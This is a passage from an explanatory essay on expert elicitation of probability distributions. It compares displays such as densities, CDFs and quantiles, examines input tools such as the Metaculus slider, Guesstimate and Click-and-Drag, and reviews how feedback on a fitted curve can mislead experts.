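Confusion caused much of the trouble with direct questions. About 60% of the people who stated quantiles put at least one out of order, which is impossible with a histogram. After Goldstein and Rothschild removed those people, the average error of the rest was still 26% larger than with the histogram. A facilitator would notice out-of-order quantiles and ask about them, so pictures probably help less in a real session than they did in this study.

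The task also differs from expert judgement. The participants were reporting numbers they had just seen, while an expert usually has to weigh incomplete evidence of different kinds. The experiment also had no fitted curve, because the histogram was the answer. It is good evidence for letting people draw a histogram, but only indirect evidence for feedback. Building the whole histogram may remind people of extreme values they would otherwise leave out, and looking at a fitted curve might do the same.

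In *A Competition Among New Methods For Eliciting Probability Distributions*, Rothschild, Goldstein and Teschner compared seven graphical tools with the traditional questions, again using laypeople. Even the most complicated graphical tools took less time than the questions and gave more accurate results.

### Choosing a display

A facilitator can show the same fitted distribution in several ways, and each hides something.

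| Display | Easy to see | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Peak and skew | How much probability a thin tail holds |
| CDF | Probability up to any value | Skew, or a second peak |
| Fitted quantiles | Misfit, and where the tails lie | Overall shape |
| Simulated outcomes | What an unusual case would look like | Exact probabilities |

On a density plot for the leadership election, the 6% chance of a majority is a small area at the right-hand edge, and an expert could approve the curve's overall shape without noticing it. The translator's fifth quickest page is an example of the last kind of display, because he had to imagine a particular page from a particular book.

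van Lenthe (1993), in *A blueprint of ELI*, describes a less usual display. His program shows the expert the scores her distribution would earn for different true values, and keeps the density itself out of sight. This turns an abstract question about density into one about which outcomes she would be sorry to have scored badly on.

Goldstein and Rothschild mention a 1987 study by Ibrekk and Morgan in which untrained people preferred histograms to eight other displays, including CDFs and smooth densities. However, people do not necessarily understand their preferred display best. According to *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, researchers who observed experienced Bayesian statisticians found that the choice of visualisation could affect even the priors that these statisticians set.

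There is no settled advice on which display to use. *Towards Visualization Supported Uncertainty Elicitation* (2025) reports that visual analytics researchers have yet to develop good practices for designing and evaluating elicitation interfaces. Bojke and colleagues found that the recommendations for almost every choice in elicitation have little empirical evidence behind them. Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to show a density for the overall shape and then two or three tail figures as concrete cases, since the translator's session suggests that a second display can reveal what the first does not.

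### Input tools on forecasting websites

Forecasting websites have no facilitator, so the input tool has to provide the feedback. On Metaculus, where members of the public forecast future events, a person answering a numerical question drags a slider and sees a bell curve change shape as she moves it. If she thinks the answer could lie in either of two separate regions, she can add up to four independent bell curves and give each a weight. Her score depends on the curve's height at the value that occurs, which gives her a reason to look at parts of the curve she might otherwise ignore.

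Metaculus still chooses the family of distributions. Its earlier update, *Numerical question updates*, replaced the normal distribution with the logistic to make the tails "slightly less punishing". The chance of exceeding a value four times as far above the median as the upper quartile is 0.35% for a normal distribution and 1.2% for a logistic with the same quartiles. The update also allowed open-ended ranges, so forecasters could give some probability to values beyond the end of the graph.

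Other tools require less from the user. In Guesstimate, which people use to build models with uncertain inputs, a user can type a range such as "5 to 30". According to Guesstimate's *Input types*, the program can turn this into one of three kinds of distribution. If the user picks the normal, it treats the range as a symmetric 90% interval. If the range were for the percentage of cows with a disease, the fitted distribution would give about a 1% chance to a negative percentage, which the user would discover only by looking at the curve.

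Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, tested four tools on 372 people. Each person used one tool to copy 24 shapes on a screen, with 15 or 45 seconds for each. A perfect copy scored 100. One tool imitated Metaculus, with a single bell curve and three handles. In Click-and-Drag, Crosetto and de Haan's own tool, people placed points with a mouse and the software joined them with straight lines.

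| Tool | Average score | Score for shapes with two peaks | Left the tool untouched when forecasting a temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-and-Drag | 60.6 | 54.1 | 3% |
| A slider for each bin | 49.1 | 50.4 | 4% |
| Typed numbers | 42.8 | 43.5 | 14% |
| Imitation of Metaculus | 47.4 | 37.4 | 20% |

The imitation did worst on shapes with two peaks because it offered only a single bell curve. Someone using the real site could add a second curve. Copying a picture against the clock also measures how easy a tool is to control, which is only part of stating a belief well. Still, a forecaster who cannot use a tool to copy a shape she can see is unlikely to express her own beliefs accurately with it.

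### How feedback can mislead

An expert may accept a curve because the software drew it. The last column of the table gives some idea of the risk. When Crosetto and de Haan asked for forecasts of New York's temperature on a future date, a fifth of the people using the imitation of Metaculus left the opening bell curve unchanged. They earned nothing for these forecasts, so many of them probably didn't bother to adjust it. But a researcher who recorded only the final curves would have counted the software's default as their opinion.

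In the small trial by Veen and colleagues, all nine people said that the fitted curve represented their beliefs accurately, although three of them had not understood what the counters meant in at least one version they used. They may have corrected the curve by eye, or they may just have been agreeable. Either way, an expert's approval of a fitted curve is weak evidence that it represents their beliefs.

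A facilitator can get better evidence by asking the experts for a number before she shows them the fitted one. In the leadership election, she could ask for the chance of a majority and then show them the 6% from the fitted beta distribution. If the experts say 15%, they can discuss the difference, whereas they might have accepted 6% if they had seen it first.

The facilitator could also show experts two curves that fit the quartiles reasonably well and ask which is closer to what they believe. The beta gives nearly a 5% chance to a share below 15%, while a three-term metalog gives 0.14%. Experts who cannot tell 5% from 7% may still have a view on whether the chance is one in twenty or one in seven hundred.

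Experts may also adjust a curve until it looks tidy, as they may with counters in the roulette method. Crosetto and de Haan favour Click-and-Drag partly because its temperature forecasts were smoother, with fewer odd spikes, but a tool that joins points with straight lines would smooth anybody's forecast. The 95% interval they calculated for the 2022 temperature was 23°F wide with Click-and-Drag and 66°F wide with typed numbers, although everyone had answered the same question. A difference that large probably comes more from the tools than from what people believed about the weather. The facilitator should ask for a reason whenever an expert changes a number, and should not accept a better-looking curve as a reason.

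Studying her own distribution could also make an expert too sure of it. Haran and colleagues had found that constructing a distribution reduced overconfidence, but Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, report that it usually increased overconfidence, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed. They were not testing feedback on a fitted curve, but inspecting and approving her own curve several times might affect an expert in the same way. It is therefore safer for the facilitator to challenge her plausible range before showing her any curve, as SHELF does.

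Feedback also takes time, and tired experts tend to agree with whatever they are shown. In a project with dozens of quantities, the facilitator cannot take each expert through several displays and revisions for every quantity. The facilitator can limit the check to the figures that affect the client's decision, such as the probability of a wait over 100 days when the hospital is deciding on emergency cover.

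Finally, as Gosling points out, feedback cannot give experts a precision they lack. It helps an expert reject curves she finds wrong, but not choose among those she finds acceptable. Suppose the waiting-time expert rejects the gamma's 2% as too low, but would accept anything from 4% to 8%. That whole range lies above the 3% at which the hospital would pay for emergency cover, so the decision is the same whichever value is used. If she would accept 2% as readily as 7%, the analyst should give the hospital both figures, because reporting only the curve she was shown would hide how little she knows about long waits.
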